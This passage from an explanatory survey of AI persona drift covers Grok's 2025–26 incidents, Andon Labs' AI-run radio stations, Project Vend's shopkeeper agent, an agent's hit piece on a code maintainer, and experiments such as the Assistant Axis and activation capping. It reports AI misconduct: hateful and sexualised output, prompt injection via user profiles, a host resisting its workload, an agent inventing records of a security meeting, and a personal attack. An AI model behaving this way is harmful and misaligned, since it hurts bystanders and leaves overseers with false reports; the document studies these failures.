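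The incident also exposed a weakness in the measures from May. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, searched the history of xAI's published prompts for the line about offending people and found that it had never been there. This is consistent with xAI's account, in which the harness added the text from elsewhere. It also means that someone who had read every published change could not have foreseen the problem. Willison noted that xAI updated the public copy by hand, and argued that it should update automatically whenever a new prompt went live. But even an automatic copy of the prompt file would have missed text that other code attached later.

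### "Too compliant to user prompts"

Musk at first mainly blamed users, and some of the incidents fit that explanation well. TheWrap's *X User Threatens to Sue Elon Musk After Grok AI Devises Plan* describes a user who asked Grok how to break into the home of Will Stancil, a political commentator, and got a plan that included a sexual assault.

The historian Angus Johnston objected that manipulation could not fully explain Grok's posts, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*. He wrote that Grok itself started one of the most widely shared antisemitic exchanges, in a thread with no earlier bigotry, and continued when several users pushed back. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) also reports that some of the Nazi references came without prompting. The Steinberg exchange seems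 to have started in much the same way, since the troll's reported words were cruel but not about Jews, and Grok added the remark about the surname.

If Johnston is right, then at least in that thread Grok was not "too compliant", because a model that simply gave users what they wanted would have backed down when they objected. Johnston's argument is less of a problem for xAI's longer account, because two of the three lines could produce offensive replies regardless of what the thread contained: one encouraged Grok to offend, and another told it to be engaging. But the argument does weaken the company's summary of that account, which was that old code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts".

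Musk later combined the two causes, blaming "a system prompt regression that allowed people to manipulate Grok", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler*. xAI's statement was also inconsistent about the cause. The company named faulty code as the root cause, but said it switched the account off because of "increased abusive usage".

Grok produced several more explanations. One reply during the episode said "Elon's recent tweaks" had dialled down its "woke filters", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames user prompts for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts*. Engadget found that the web version of Grok first denied that the account had written "Heil Hitler", then blamed a troll who had exploited "a prompt injection vulnerability". On X, the account blamed an earlier version of the model. These explanations can't all be right, and there is no reason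 to think the model had access to the facts. A language model asked why it did something writes a plausible answer from whatever is in its context, which in this case could have included other people's theories.

### Grok finds its own reputation

The July replies soon came back through web search. On 13 July the researcher Riley Goodside posted a screenshot of Grok 4 Heavy, a version that cost $300 a month. When asked for its surname, it answered only "Hitler", as Tech Edition's *Grok chatbot now barred from referencing Elon Musk or calling itself Hitler* (2025) reports. This was the paid chatbot, not the reply account, so the retired instructions from 7 July are unlikely to have been involved.

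According to the xAI statement that Willison reproduced, the cause was the web search that had turned up the MechaHitler meme. xAI also described a similar fault that appeared when people asked Grok 4 what it thought about a topic. The model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company. In both cases, the assigned character didn't include an answer, so the model took one from public material.

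This is the clearest documented case of a persona's notoriety feeding back into its context. It took five days and happened without an attacker planting anything. xAI had deleted the faulty instructions by then, but the deletion did not change the search results.

In response, xAI also told Grok to avoid searching when a question concerned its own identity, behaviour or preferences. The company later added "even when asked", which suggests that users had got around the first version. The rule also applies when someone sincerely wants to know what Grok did in July 2025, since that is a question about its behaviour. It covers only searches, so users can still type the meme into a thread, as they did when the account came back and trolls called for MechaHitler's return. Grok told one of them that MechaHitler was "a bug-induced nightmare we've exterminated", according to Engadget.

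In another episode after July, Grok began praising Musk absurdly. It ranked him above Isaac Newton for genius and would name him the best at almost anything a user suggested, however degrading. PC Gamer's *Grok AI temporarily so sycophantic it claims Elon Musk is the best* quotes Musk as saying that Grok had been "manipulated by adversarial prompting". Users did choose the ridiculous questions, but that doesn't explain why the answers so consistently favoured the company's owner. In the quoted explanation, Musk mentions no change to the prompt or code that might account for it.

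### Image requests, December 2025 and January 2026

Around the turn of the year, the account caused a more serious kind of harm. It could edit pictures, and users began publicly asking it to undress people in photographs, including children. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January, according to Computer Weekly. It found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images, and 81% of those images showed people presenting as women. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

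Musk had joined in early. He asked Grok to put his own face on a picture of a man in a bikini and replied "perfect" to the result, as Masnick and Bode recount on the blog Techdirt. As reports about children spread, he said people who used Grok this way would "suffer consequences". Police have since arrested several people, some after X reported them. By July 2026, xAI was defending lawsuits over the images and suing a user over them.

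Users asked for something in plain language and the tool did it, so the failure lay in what xAI had let the tool do. The May and July explanations don't apply, because there is no sign of an unauthorised edit or a revived block of text. Vergnolle argues that the safeguards "were removed, or never built" for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She also cites internal documents, reported by the Washington Post, which suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. A team that small is hard to reconcile with the round-the-clock monitoring promised in May, unless the monitors were a separate team.

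After an overnight change to the tool, the UK's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, complained that it still allowed sexualised images "if you're willing to pay for it", according to NEN's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*. The media regulator Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Three days later it welcomed X's announcement of measures to stop the account from creating intimate images of people, but kept the investigation open. In October it narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting, according to Digital Policy Alert.

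The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks that their services create. On 26 January 2026, the European Commission announced an investigation into whether X had properly done so for Grok (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*). One issue is whether X produced a special risk report before it deployed Grok's features, according to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*.

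Vergnolle read X's three annual risk reports and found that none of them assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. She argues that Grok belonged in the reports because it is either part of X or a related system under the Act. The Commission's investigation was still open on 3 December 2026, the same week a separate EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect.

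### Text in profiles, August 2026

In August 2026 Grok accused Musk, without evidence, of viewing child abuse material and called for his assassination. InternetUA's *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити* (2026), which summarises a report by Futurism, says that users had planted the claims in their own X profiles and got the model to repeat them. When asked for an explanation, Grok called this prompt injection. That label would fit if the profiles contained instructions, but the summary doesn't reproduce the profile text, and Grok has a poor record of explaining its own behaviour. If the profiles contained only false statements, the fault was instead that Grok relied on a bad source.

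In November 2026, *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Grok had rebuked its owner over the company he kept on X. Since July 2025, xAI's published instructions had told Grok to base its answers on its own analysis and not on Musk's stated beliefs. Criticism of Musk is therefore not a malfunction in itself, and the persona may have been working as described.

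### Edits, code and users

The table separates the causes as far as the public evidence allows.

| Incident | Operator's edits and choices | Harness code | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| "White genocide", May 2025 | Unauthorised change to the prompt | No fault reported | Asked about unrelated subjects |
| Antisemitic replies, July 2025 | "Politically incorrect" line added days earlier; effect unknown | Revived retired instructions for 16 hours | Goaded Grok in some threads, objected in at least one |
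| "Hitler" as surname, July 2025 | No instruction yet against searching for its identity | Web search brought in the meme | Asked a simple question |
| Praise of Musk, after July 2025 | None acknowledged | None reported | Musk blamed adversarial prompts |
| Sexualised images, 2025–26 | Released image editing with weak limits | None reported | Asked for the images directly |
| Claims about Musk, August 2026 | None reported | Profile text apparently reached the model | Planted the claims in their profiles |

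An outsider can make a first guess at the cause by comparing threads. If the same odd reply turns up under unrelated questions from many people, as in May, the cause is probably something all the conversations share, such as the prompt. If hostile replies appear only in hostile threads, user pressure is more likely, although an instruction to match the tone of the thread would produce the same pattern. The best test is to send the same threads to the model with and without the suspect instruction. xAI did something similar in July 2025, but outsiders could not repeat it at the time because they didn't have the full text the model had received.

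## Observation of AI personas running for months

Incident reports seldom capture slow change, so evidence of it has to come from records kept while nothing newsworthy is happening. Andon Labs, a startup that puts AI agents in charge of small businesses and reports what goes wrong, kept such records on four internet radio stations it started in December 2025. Its *We let four AIs run radio stations. Here's what happened* (2026) covers roughly the first five months.

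### Four stations, one prompt

A different model hosted each station. When the report came out on 13 May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 ran Thinking Frequencies, GPT-5.5 ran OpenAIR, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran Backlink Broadcast and Grok 4.3 ran Grok and Roll Radio. At least three of the stations had begun with earlier models. The company calls the hosts DJ Claude, DJ GPT, DJ Gemini and DJ Grok, whichever version is running.

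All four hosts got the same starting prompt and $20 to buy songs. Their instructions were to develop a radio personality and turn a profit, and they were told that, as far as they knew, they would broadcast forever. The prompt didn't assign or describe a character, so the only baseline for drift is how each host sounded in its first days.

For the first months, the harness ran the model in a short loop of picking a song, queuing it, writing commentary and checking X for posts to answer. The model could also search the web, edit its own programme schedule, read the listener figures and manage the money. The hosts later took phone calls too. Nobody at the company approved a song or script before it aired.

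Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, answering questions in the Hacker News forum discussion *We let AIs run radio stations*, said the aim was to learn whether AIs can run companies, not to make good radio. That helps explain why Andon Labs left a visibly broken station on the air.

### What the hosts ended up saying

Andon Labs judged DJ Gemini arguably the best of the four in its first week. Running on Gemini 3 Pro, it introduced "Here Comes the Sun" with a story about George Harrison writing the song in Eric Clapton's garden. Within about four days it was short of material. It began describing historical disasters and following each with a song that made a grim joke of it. After an account of the 1970 Bhola cyclone, which killed an estimated 500,000 people, it played "Timber" by Pitbull and Ke$ha. Its reasoning text shows it chose the song for the line "it's going down".

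On 17 December Andon Labs replaced Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash, and corporate jargon such as "structural recalibration" began to appear in the broadcasts. The phrase "Stay in the manifest" first appeared on 6 January. Four days later DJ Gemini was using it 80 times a day, and by 14 January 229 times a day, or about once every six minutes. By February the host was rotating through eight show names according to the time of day, including "The System Pulse" at 4 am and "The Operational Manifest" at 5 am. The shows all had the same paragraph structure, jargon and sign-off, and this template filled about 99% of DJ Gemini's commentary for 84 days.

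DJ Claude drifted in its subject matter. After an immigration agent killed Renée Good in Minneapolis in January 2026, the host, then running on Claude Haiku 4.5, covered the story. The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* reports that DJ Claude named her on air and condemned the White House.

DJ Claude also spent the rest of its budget on protest songs, according to The Decoder. It linked unrelated songs to the news. In one broadcast quoted by a Hacker News user, it described tear gas in the streets of Minneapolis and protesters demanding accountability, then played Katy Perry's "Roar" as a song about refusing to be silent. Radio Nova, an Irish music station, quotes DJ Claude's on-air appeal: "You still have TIME to refuse orders."

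The host also talked often about unions, strikes and work-life balance. It applied the same arguments to its own 24-hour schedule and tried to quit. In a long broadcast on 4 March, it said the system was "designed to keep me performing". Andon Labs sent automated messages of encouragement to keep the station going, but DJ Claude treated them as coming from an authority figure. This gave it more material for the same theme, and it became more defiant.

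DJ Grok didn't separate its working notes from its script. Mathematical typesetting code leaked into the broadcasts, and one segment consisted entirely of the word "post". For 84 days it announced about every three minutes that the weather was 56 degrees with clear skies, which works out to roughly 40,000 times. It then became stuck on UFOs, in rambling announcements that sometimes still included the weather. It also boasted of deals with "xAI sponsors" and "crypto sponsors", none of which existed.

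DJ GPT hardly changed. It spoke in slow prose, more like a short story than a DJ's talk between songs, and mentioned producers and release years. The Decoder reports that its type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total, was 35%, well above the other hosts' ratios. The ratio falls as a text gets longer, so the comparison is fair only if the samples were of similar length. DJ GPT mentioned real political entities 1.3 times a day on average and never more than 11 times in a day, while each of the other hosts passed 100 mentions on several days.

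### Why the habits lasted

Listeners probably caused little of this. The stations broadcast for months to almost nobody, according to Shimabukuro (2026), who summarised a later Andon Labs report with help from ChatGPT. So the early changes are examples of persona drift without an attacker.

The loop is the most likely cause of the repetition. Such a harness normally adds each commentary to the history that the model reads before writing the next one, and language models tend to continue patterns in their context. If 40 of the last 50 commentaries end with "Stay in the manifest", the phrase looks like the station's standard sign-off, and the model will probably write it again. DJ Gemini's counts fit this explanation, since the phrase went from its first use to 229 uses a day in only eight days. Andon Labs did not test the explanation by running a copy of the host without its old commentary.

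The programme schedule may have made the habit harder to lose. DJ Gemini wrote its own schedule, and a show called "The Operational Manifest" aired every morning. A show name in a saved schedule works like a note in long-term memory, because the harness can return it to the model long after the original conversation has left the context.

DJ Claude's case also shows how a web search can introduce a new theme. Nothing in the starting prompt concerned Minneapolis. Once the story was in the context, it became an obvious topic to discuss and search for again, and further searches would return more material about it. The Decoder quotes Andon Labs as calling the fixation on this event "probably arbitrary". The company thinks the host would have taken up another cause in a different week.

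None of this explains why DJ GPT, which started from the same prompt, stayed steady. Its models may be less prone to copying themselves, or it may never have come across a phrase or story that set off the same process.

### What passes to a new model

When an operator replaces the model, the harness keeps its records, so the new model inherits the schedule the old one wrote, the songs it bought and any saved history. The new model can therefore pick up old phrases from those records, just as the old model kept repeating them. At the stations, a swap seems to have ended one habit, left another partly in place and replaced a third with something no better.

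DJ Gemini seems to have stopped using its template when its model was retired. If the template began at the start of February, its 84 days ran to the end of April, and Andon Labs retired Gemini 3 Flash on 28 April. In mid-May, a listener on Hacker News who had heard the station for a few hours under Gemini 3.1 Pro thought it was quite good, though another called its presenting "grating and terrible". The first listener also noticed that DJ Gemini had a new habit of mentioning its tip jar almost every time it spoke. Petersson replied that this annoyed the company too, and that the company had tried to make the host sound more like a chief executive and less like a beggar.

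DJ Claude's political leaning partly persisted after the station switched from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7 in April. The station has apparently been more stable since then, but in May another Hacker News user heard it playing a lot of union protest music with commentary, including the 1931 song "Which Side Are You On?". Haiku 4.5 may have filled the library with protest songs, which Opus 4.7 then inherited. The user also thought the host was easy to steer towards politics, so audience requests could have contributed. The two models may also share a political leaning, since both come from Anthropic.

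After Grok 4.3 took over in May, new faults replaced DJ Grok's earlier one. Only about 3% of the 5,404 messages it generated contained anything to say on air, though The Decoder reports that Andon Labs found those more human than ever. Around the public launch, it kept repeating, in slightly different voices, a sentence about playing "All Blues" by Miles Davis. A listener heard it still repeating the sentence five hours after the first complaint. One commenter guessed that the history had outgrown the context and pushed out the system prompt. That would resemble the case of the agent Paul, whose persona description was missing. lukaspetersson blamed the model, writing that Grok 4.3 was "not doing so well".

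| Host | Habit | Extent | After a change of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJ Gemini | One template of corporate jargon | About 99% of commentary for 84 days; catchphrase up to 229 times a day | Template apparently gone; frequent mentions of a tip jar |
| DJ Claude | Protest politics | Spent the rest of its budget on protest songs | More stable, but still playing protest songs in May |
| DJ Grok | One weather report | About every three minutes for 84 days | Mostly silent, then stuck on one sentence |
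| DJ GPT | No marked habit | 1.3 political mentions a day | No change reported |

The harness also changed. Andon Labs thought the simple loop was partly to blame for the stations' poor earnings, and before the May report it moved all four to the fuller system it uses for its shop and café. That system lets the agents send emails and manage longer tasks. Any improvement that spring could therefore have come from the new harness as well as the new models.

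### When the audience arrived

The stations launched publicly on 14 May 2026. Thousands of people tuned in, and some tried to manipulate the hosts. Shimabukuro describes what followed, drawing on Andon Labs' report of 7 July, *Andon FM, Six Weeks Later*. DJ Grok accepted a one-dollar payment, treated the payer as a major sponsor and mentioned it 131 times. Listeners persuaded DJ Gemini to change languages. It once broadcast a Nazi marching song and then apologised.

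A sponsor who paid one dollar got more than a hundred mentions on a public station. Donors could evidently send messages to the host, because a Hacker News user heard a station thank a donor who had asked for more variety and then play a Bill Evans tune. If the harness saved the sponsor's message, the message could have reappeared in later contexts. The loop could also have kept repeating the name without a saved message, as it had apparently done with the weather. DJ Grok had boasted of imaginary sponsors before, so mentioning a real one fitted an existing habit.

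Shimabukuro doesn't quote any message that came with the payment, so it is unclear whether this was manipulation or prompt injection. The practical problem for the operator is much the same either way, because a stranger kept affecting the broadcast long after the payment arrived.

The steadiest host did not attract the largest audience. DJ Claude's station had 41% of the total listening time after the launch, with about 11,200 hours and $2,662 in revenue. DJ Gemini had 9,700 hours and $1,948, DJ GPT 4,300 hours and $586, and DJ Grok 2,400 hours and $505. Andon Labs observed that DJ Claude often acknowledged individual listeners and developed a warmer style, while DJ GPT engaged with them less. An operator judging its hosts by income would have had a reason to prefer DJ Claude to the host that caused the least trouble. But curiosity about the stations' odd reputations may also have drawn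 listeners. The company eventually paused DJ Grok's station.

The audiences were small. The four stations had a combined 27,600 listening hours between the launch and the July report, an average of 20 to 30 listeners at any moment across all four. A persona with millions of followers would face far more attempts to steer it.

### One run per station

A commenter on Hacker News objected that each set-up had only one run, so the results could be "the destination of a random walk of topics". This is the most serious weakness of the experiment. If Andon Labs had started five Claude stations on the same day, the model would be the likely cause if all five had turned to protest, and chance would be the better explanation if only one had. The counts show that large changes can happen without an attacker, but they are a poor basis for ranking the four developers' models.

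Andon Labs also had no control group. For example, it did not run a second DJ Gemini with a persona anchor, or one that started each day with an empty history, so the experiment can't show whether either measure would have prevented the jargon. The hosts were less independent than Petersson's phrase "without humans in the loop" suggests, because the company replaced models, changed the harness, sent encouragement to DJ Claude and tried to alter DJ Gemini's manner.

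Continuous radio is also an unusual job for a persona, because the hosts had to fill every hour for months with hardly anyone to reply to. Pip, the ferry company's deckhand, would speak only when a passenger wrote something, so the model would always have someone else's words to respond to. That should make this kind of repetition less likely, though it also gives strangers more chances to interfere.

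Ordinary software could have stopped some of the repetition. Grok and Roll Radio played "Sandstorm" by Darude 228 times in 14 days, according to station statistics that one commenter cited. Another commenter, who used to work in radio, described scheduling systems from 20 years ago that limited how often a station could play the same artist. A similar rule for phrases might have caught "Stay in the manifest" within days, although the host could then have started repeating a different phrase.

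### Claudius the shopkeeper

Andon Labs had already worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, in which an agent dealt with customers from the start. For about a month in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office under the name Claudius. It chose the stock, set prices and answered customers on Slack. Its full history would not fit in its context, so it kept notes on things like its cash balance. Nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees, so it was not fully a public persona, but many of them enjoyed testing it.

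According to Anthropic's account of the project, customers talked Claudius into providing numerous discount codes, and it gave some goods away, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered staff a 25% discount when almost all its customers were staff. Claudius agreed this was a problem and announced it would end the discounts, but within days it was offering them again. Anthropic suggested that the model's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests.

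Claudius's confusion about its identity began on 31 March 2025, when it described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent person at Andon Labs called Sarah. When an Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It then claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the cartoon family in The Simpsons. The next morning it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After employees replied that a language model could not wear clothes or make deliveries, Claudius tried to email Anthropic's security staff.

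Claudius's notes then recorded a meeting with the security team that never took place. According to the notes, Claudius was told that somebody had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. It gave employees this explanation and went back to running the shop. Anthropic could not say why the episode had started or how Claudius had recovered. The false record happened to coincide with a return to normal behaviour, but a harness that puts a model's own notes back into its context could just as easily preserve a delusion.

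The second phase of the project, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used newer Claude models, better tools and a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents also sometimes exchanged messages all night and ended up writing about "eternal transcendence". The radio hosts had drifted in a similar way when they had little to respond to besides their own output. One of the more effective changes was a procedure requiring Claudius to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

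### The MJ Rathbun agent

Claudius mostly cost its operators money, but in February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun publicly attacked a stranger. The agent had proposed a change to Matplotlib, a widely used charting library for the Python programming language. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal because the project had reserved that task for human contributors. The agent then looked into his past work and published a blog post with his name in the title. In the post, it accused him of gatekeeping and prejudice, and speculated that he felt threatened.

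Shambaugh told the story on his blog in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent later posted an apology and kept proposing changes to other projects. Matias (2026) linked to Shambaugh's account in November and asked whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used for harassment. Matias expected both deliberate and unintentional cases to become more common.

MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, an open-source harness that stores an agent's character in a text file called SOUL.md. The anonymous operator contacted Shambaugh after the attack and supplied the file. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God", encouraged strong opinions and included the instruction "Don't stand down". It contained no instruction to attack anyone. The operator said they had supervised the agent minimally, and denied ordering the post or reading it before publication.

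If that account is true, a short and fairly ordinary description of a combative character was enough to contribute to a personal attack after somebody rejected the agent's work. But the operator had an obvious interest in denying responsibility. It's also impossible to tell from the file alone how much the description mattered, because the agent might have written something similar without it. To find out, somebody would need to give the same model the same rejection many times, with and without the combative lines.

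It is also unclear who wrote the character. OpenClaw's standard file includes text inviting the agent to update it. The agent had used several models from different providers, and the operator could not say which of them had added or changed some of the lines. The operator suspected that the file had drifted after the agent was connected to Moltbook, the forum for AI agents. If an agent can rewrite its own description, a change made in one conversation can become part of the instructions for the next, and any model that takes over will read the altered file as its assigned character.

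## Controlled experiments on persona drift

Controlled experiments run the same kind of conversation many times and change one condition, whereas each radio station ran only once. Their results mostly show that persona drift happens, but differ on how. In some experiments the character fades a little with each exchange, while in others it stays stable until the persona description goes missing, then breaks down at once.

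### Eight rounds of self-chat

Much of the later work builds on *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other, with one playing the user. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French". To test the copy that wasn't playing the user, the researchers went back to a given round, replaced the user's message with a fixed question and scored the answer. Short programs scored the answers, for example by estimating the probability that a text is in French, so the test needed no human or AI judge.

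Across 200 conversations, Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B on average followed its prompt less and less over eight rounds. It also began to follow its partner's prompt, though it had seen only the messages the partner wrote under that prompt. The second result is more worrying for a bot that talks to strangers, and Li and colleagues warned that attackers might exploit it.

They proposed that the drift came from a loss of attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier text when it writes the next word. In a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B, they tracked the share of attention that went to the system prompt. It stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns. This doesn't match simple dilution, which would shrink the share steadily with every added word. But the published measurement covers only 12 conversations and one small component of the network, and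 it shows only that attention to the system prompt and obedience to it fell together.

If drift happens because the model loses attention to the system prompt, increasing that attention should help. The researchers' method, split-softmax, raises the system prompt's share of attention from π to πᵏ, where *k* is between 0 and 1, and leaves the remainder for the rest of the text. With *k* = 0.5, a share of 10% becomes about 32%. Split-softmax made the model follow the system prompt more closely, especially in early rounds. Repeating the system prompt before the user's messages worked better in later rounds but used up context. Both methods reduced accuracy somewhat on a general-knowledge test, and applying them more strongly reduced it further. An operator who rents a closed model can't change how its attention is calculated, so repetition is the practical choice.

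### A hundred rounds

Eight rounds is short, and LLaMA 2 is now an old model. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested seven newer models over more than 100 rounds. Each model played eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt. In some conversations the user interviewed the character about itself, and in others the user wanted practical help, such as a shortbread recipe. The researchers cut the conversations at regular points and asked the model the same test questions at each.

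The characters lost their knowledge and style as the conversations went on, and lost them faster when the user wanted practical help. Every conversation fit well within the model's context, so the model could still read the persona description. Larger models maintained their personas better, but they also drifted.

The default assistant gradually replaced the characters. By the end, software that looks for distinctive wording found 41% fewer patterns separating a model in character from the same model with no character. This change sometimes made the model safer. When asked early on how to hurt someone, Google's Gemma 3, playing Lestat, talked about pressure points and the solar plexus. After 102 rounds, it refused. In the interview-style conversations, the models also refused harmless questions more often as the conversations went on.

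Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, found the same tendency in plainer personas. They replayed 100 scripts, each with 100 user messages, to three models. Each model answered every script once with instructions to be sarcastic, once with instructions to be cold and once with no persona. An AI judge scored all 90,000 replies on seven-point scales for qualities such as harm, warmth and inappropriateness.

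The gap between the model with and without the sarcastic persona shrank from 2.78 points to 1.16 in DeepSeek-V3 and from 2.84 to 1.12 in GPT-4o-mini. It barely shrank in Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 3.80 to 3.65, so an operator can't assume that a persona that lasts on one model will last on another. The cold persona grew warmer in all three models. Reani and colleagues let the oldest messages drop out of the context as conversations grew, which may have sped up the fading by removing early replies that the model could have imitated.

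In the running example, Pip the deckhand turned sarcastic after a summer of banter. These experiments suggest that ordinary questions about sailings would be more likely to make Pip bland than sarcastic. But the users in the experiments followed fixed scripts, so they never bantered back.

### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* examines what happens inside the model. While a model writes, every layer of its network produces a long list of numbers for each piece of text, known as activations. The researchers looked for a direction in these numbers that separates the default assistant from everyone else the model can play. They used three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and went about it as follows:

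1. They drew up 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, with five system prompts for each.
2. The model answered 240 questions under each of these prompts, which gave 1,200 answers per role. It also answered the same questions as its ordinary self.
3. An AI judge discarded answers in which the model hadn't really taken on the role.
4. The researchers averaged the activations over the remaining answers, so that each role became a single point. The ordinary assistant became a point in the same way.
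5. They subtracted the average of the role points from the assistant's point. The result is the Assistant Axis, an arrow that runs from "some other character" to "assistant".

To place a new reply on the axis, they calculate its projection, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩, by multiplying the activations *h* by the axis *v*, number by number, and adding up the results. A high value means that the model's internal state resembles the one it has as the assistant, while a low value means that it resembles some other character's but doesn't show which character.

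The arrow seems to capture something real. A standard statistical method for finding the main way a set of points differ found a similar direction from the roles alone. Pushing the activations along the arrow also changes behaviour. For example, when the researchers pushed Qwen away from the assistant end and prompted it to be an economist, it said it had been born in São Paulo.

The finding that drift occurs in therapy-like and philosophical conversations, but not in coding or writing, comes from simulated conversations in which three other AI models played the users. They held 100 conversations of up to 15 turns each on each of the four topics. The model under test had no system prompt.

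The researchers then asked what in the conversations caused the drift. They turned each user message into an embedding and used it to predict where the next reply would fall on the axis. The message alone explained 53–77% of the variation in the reply's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. The latest message therefore seems to matter more than the accumulated past. If each message pushed the model a bit further from wherever it already was, the messages should have predicted the moves well.

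This explains much of the difference between topics. Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit keep the model near the assistant end, and they make up almost all of coding conversations. The model moves away from that end when users confide distress, demand that it stop hedging or ask what its existence feels like, as they often do in therapy and philosophy conversations. It is less clear why these messages have this effect. Assistant training may contain many more task requests than confessions, but the paper doesn't test that.

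It also helps explain why Luz de Araujo and colleagues saw assigned personas fade faster when users wanted practical help. A request for a recipe pulls the model towards its usual assistant persona, whatever character the operator has assigned. In one case study, a user told Qwen to act as a broker of inside information, and it complied. After a run of ordinary how-to questions brought it back towards the assistant persona, it refused to help with a fake passport in about half of the attempts.

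### Activation capping

If harmful behaviour tends to occur far from the assistant end, one remedy is to stop the model from going there. Activation capping changes the activations at a chosen layer whenever their projection falls below a limit, τ:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

Suppose τ is 10 and the axis *v* has length one. If the projection is 12, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If it is 7, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3*v* and brings the projection back up to 10. The formula only sets a floor on the projection, and the model can still vary in every other direction.

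The researchers got the best results by applying the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers, or 16 of Llama's 80, in the middle to later part of the network. They set the limit at the 25th percentile of the projections in their data, which is close to the ordinary assistant's usual value. These settings reduced harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's safety training) by nearly 60%. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall. In one conversation, the original Llama had endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. When the researchers replayed the conversation with the capped version, its reply identified the danger.

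The researchers chose these settings by trying many and keeping the best, so the same settings might do somewhat worse on new material. Capping also requires access to the model's internals, and the researchers did not test it on a frontier model. Another problem for a public persona is that capping holds the model to the default assistant, while the operator may want a pirate or a comedian. Both roles lie far from the assistant in Qwen, so a cap tight enough to prevent harm might also weaken the character. Qwen still took on roles under the cap, but the researchers didn't measure how well it played them.

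Distance along the axis also correlated only moderately with the rate of harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52). For example, the angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

### Long coding sessions

Models stayed close to the assistant persona when coding in those 15-turn conversations, but *ContextEcho* found drift in real programming sessions that ran for hundreds of turns. To measure it, *ContextEcho* copies a session at some point, asks the copy an unrelated question and then discards the copy, so the question can't affect the session. It also asks the model the same question after meaningless filler text of equal length. An AI judge scores both answers from 0 to 3 for how much they sound like the trained assistant, and the drift is the filler score minus the session score.

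In one session of 1,242 turns, 17 of 23 models from ten organisations drifted by at least 0.30 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 drifted by 0.83 points, while Claude Opus 4.1 showed no clear drift, so the developer is a poor predictor of how much a model drifts. In a September 2026 extension, Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 showed almost no drift.

The change is milder than the word "drift" suggests. For example, a model asked for its favourite programming language in a fresh chat says it has no preferences, but after a long session it says Python. Its answers to direct questions about what it is were nearly the same in both conditions. Many users would prefer the manner models adopt after a long session, but some models also began ignoring a request for a single command with no commentary, which would break software that relies on that format.

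Compaction did not reliably reduce drift. In the first five compactions of that session, drift in four Anthropic models rose about as often as it fell, and the average change across all the sessions was near zero. This may be because a summary of a coding session is still about a coding session. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects shifted the models about as much as the real history did.

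Across 57 sessions, the effect was already present a tenth of the way through each session and declined slightly after that. In the main runs, the model saw a fixed amount of text at each point, which could have hidden a slow build-up, but the pattern was the same when the runs were repeated with the full history.

A persona anchor largely undid the change. It was a single inserted exchange of about 78 tokens (roughly 60 words) that told the model it was an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences and gave an example of a correctly formatted reply. Nearly all the models' scores returned almost to the maximum. This is limited evidence of recovery, because telling a model it has no preferences largely gives it the answer to a question about its favourite language. On new formatting tasks, a similar message that didn't mention the persona worked just as well. The exchange may therefore act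 as a general reset, and nobody has shown that it would restore an invented character such as Pip.

The size of the drift also depends on the judge. By the main judge's scores, Claude Sonnet 5 drifted by an average of 0.165 points over the 57 sessions. Other AI judges disagreed about whether the average was above or below zero, but they agreed on which models drifted more. Counts of hedging phrases and reply length, which don't require a judge, also showed a shift. The ranking of models is therefore more trustworthy than the size of the drift. All 23 models were also given a session that Claude had written, so most of them were continuing text they hadn't written.

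### Losing the persona description

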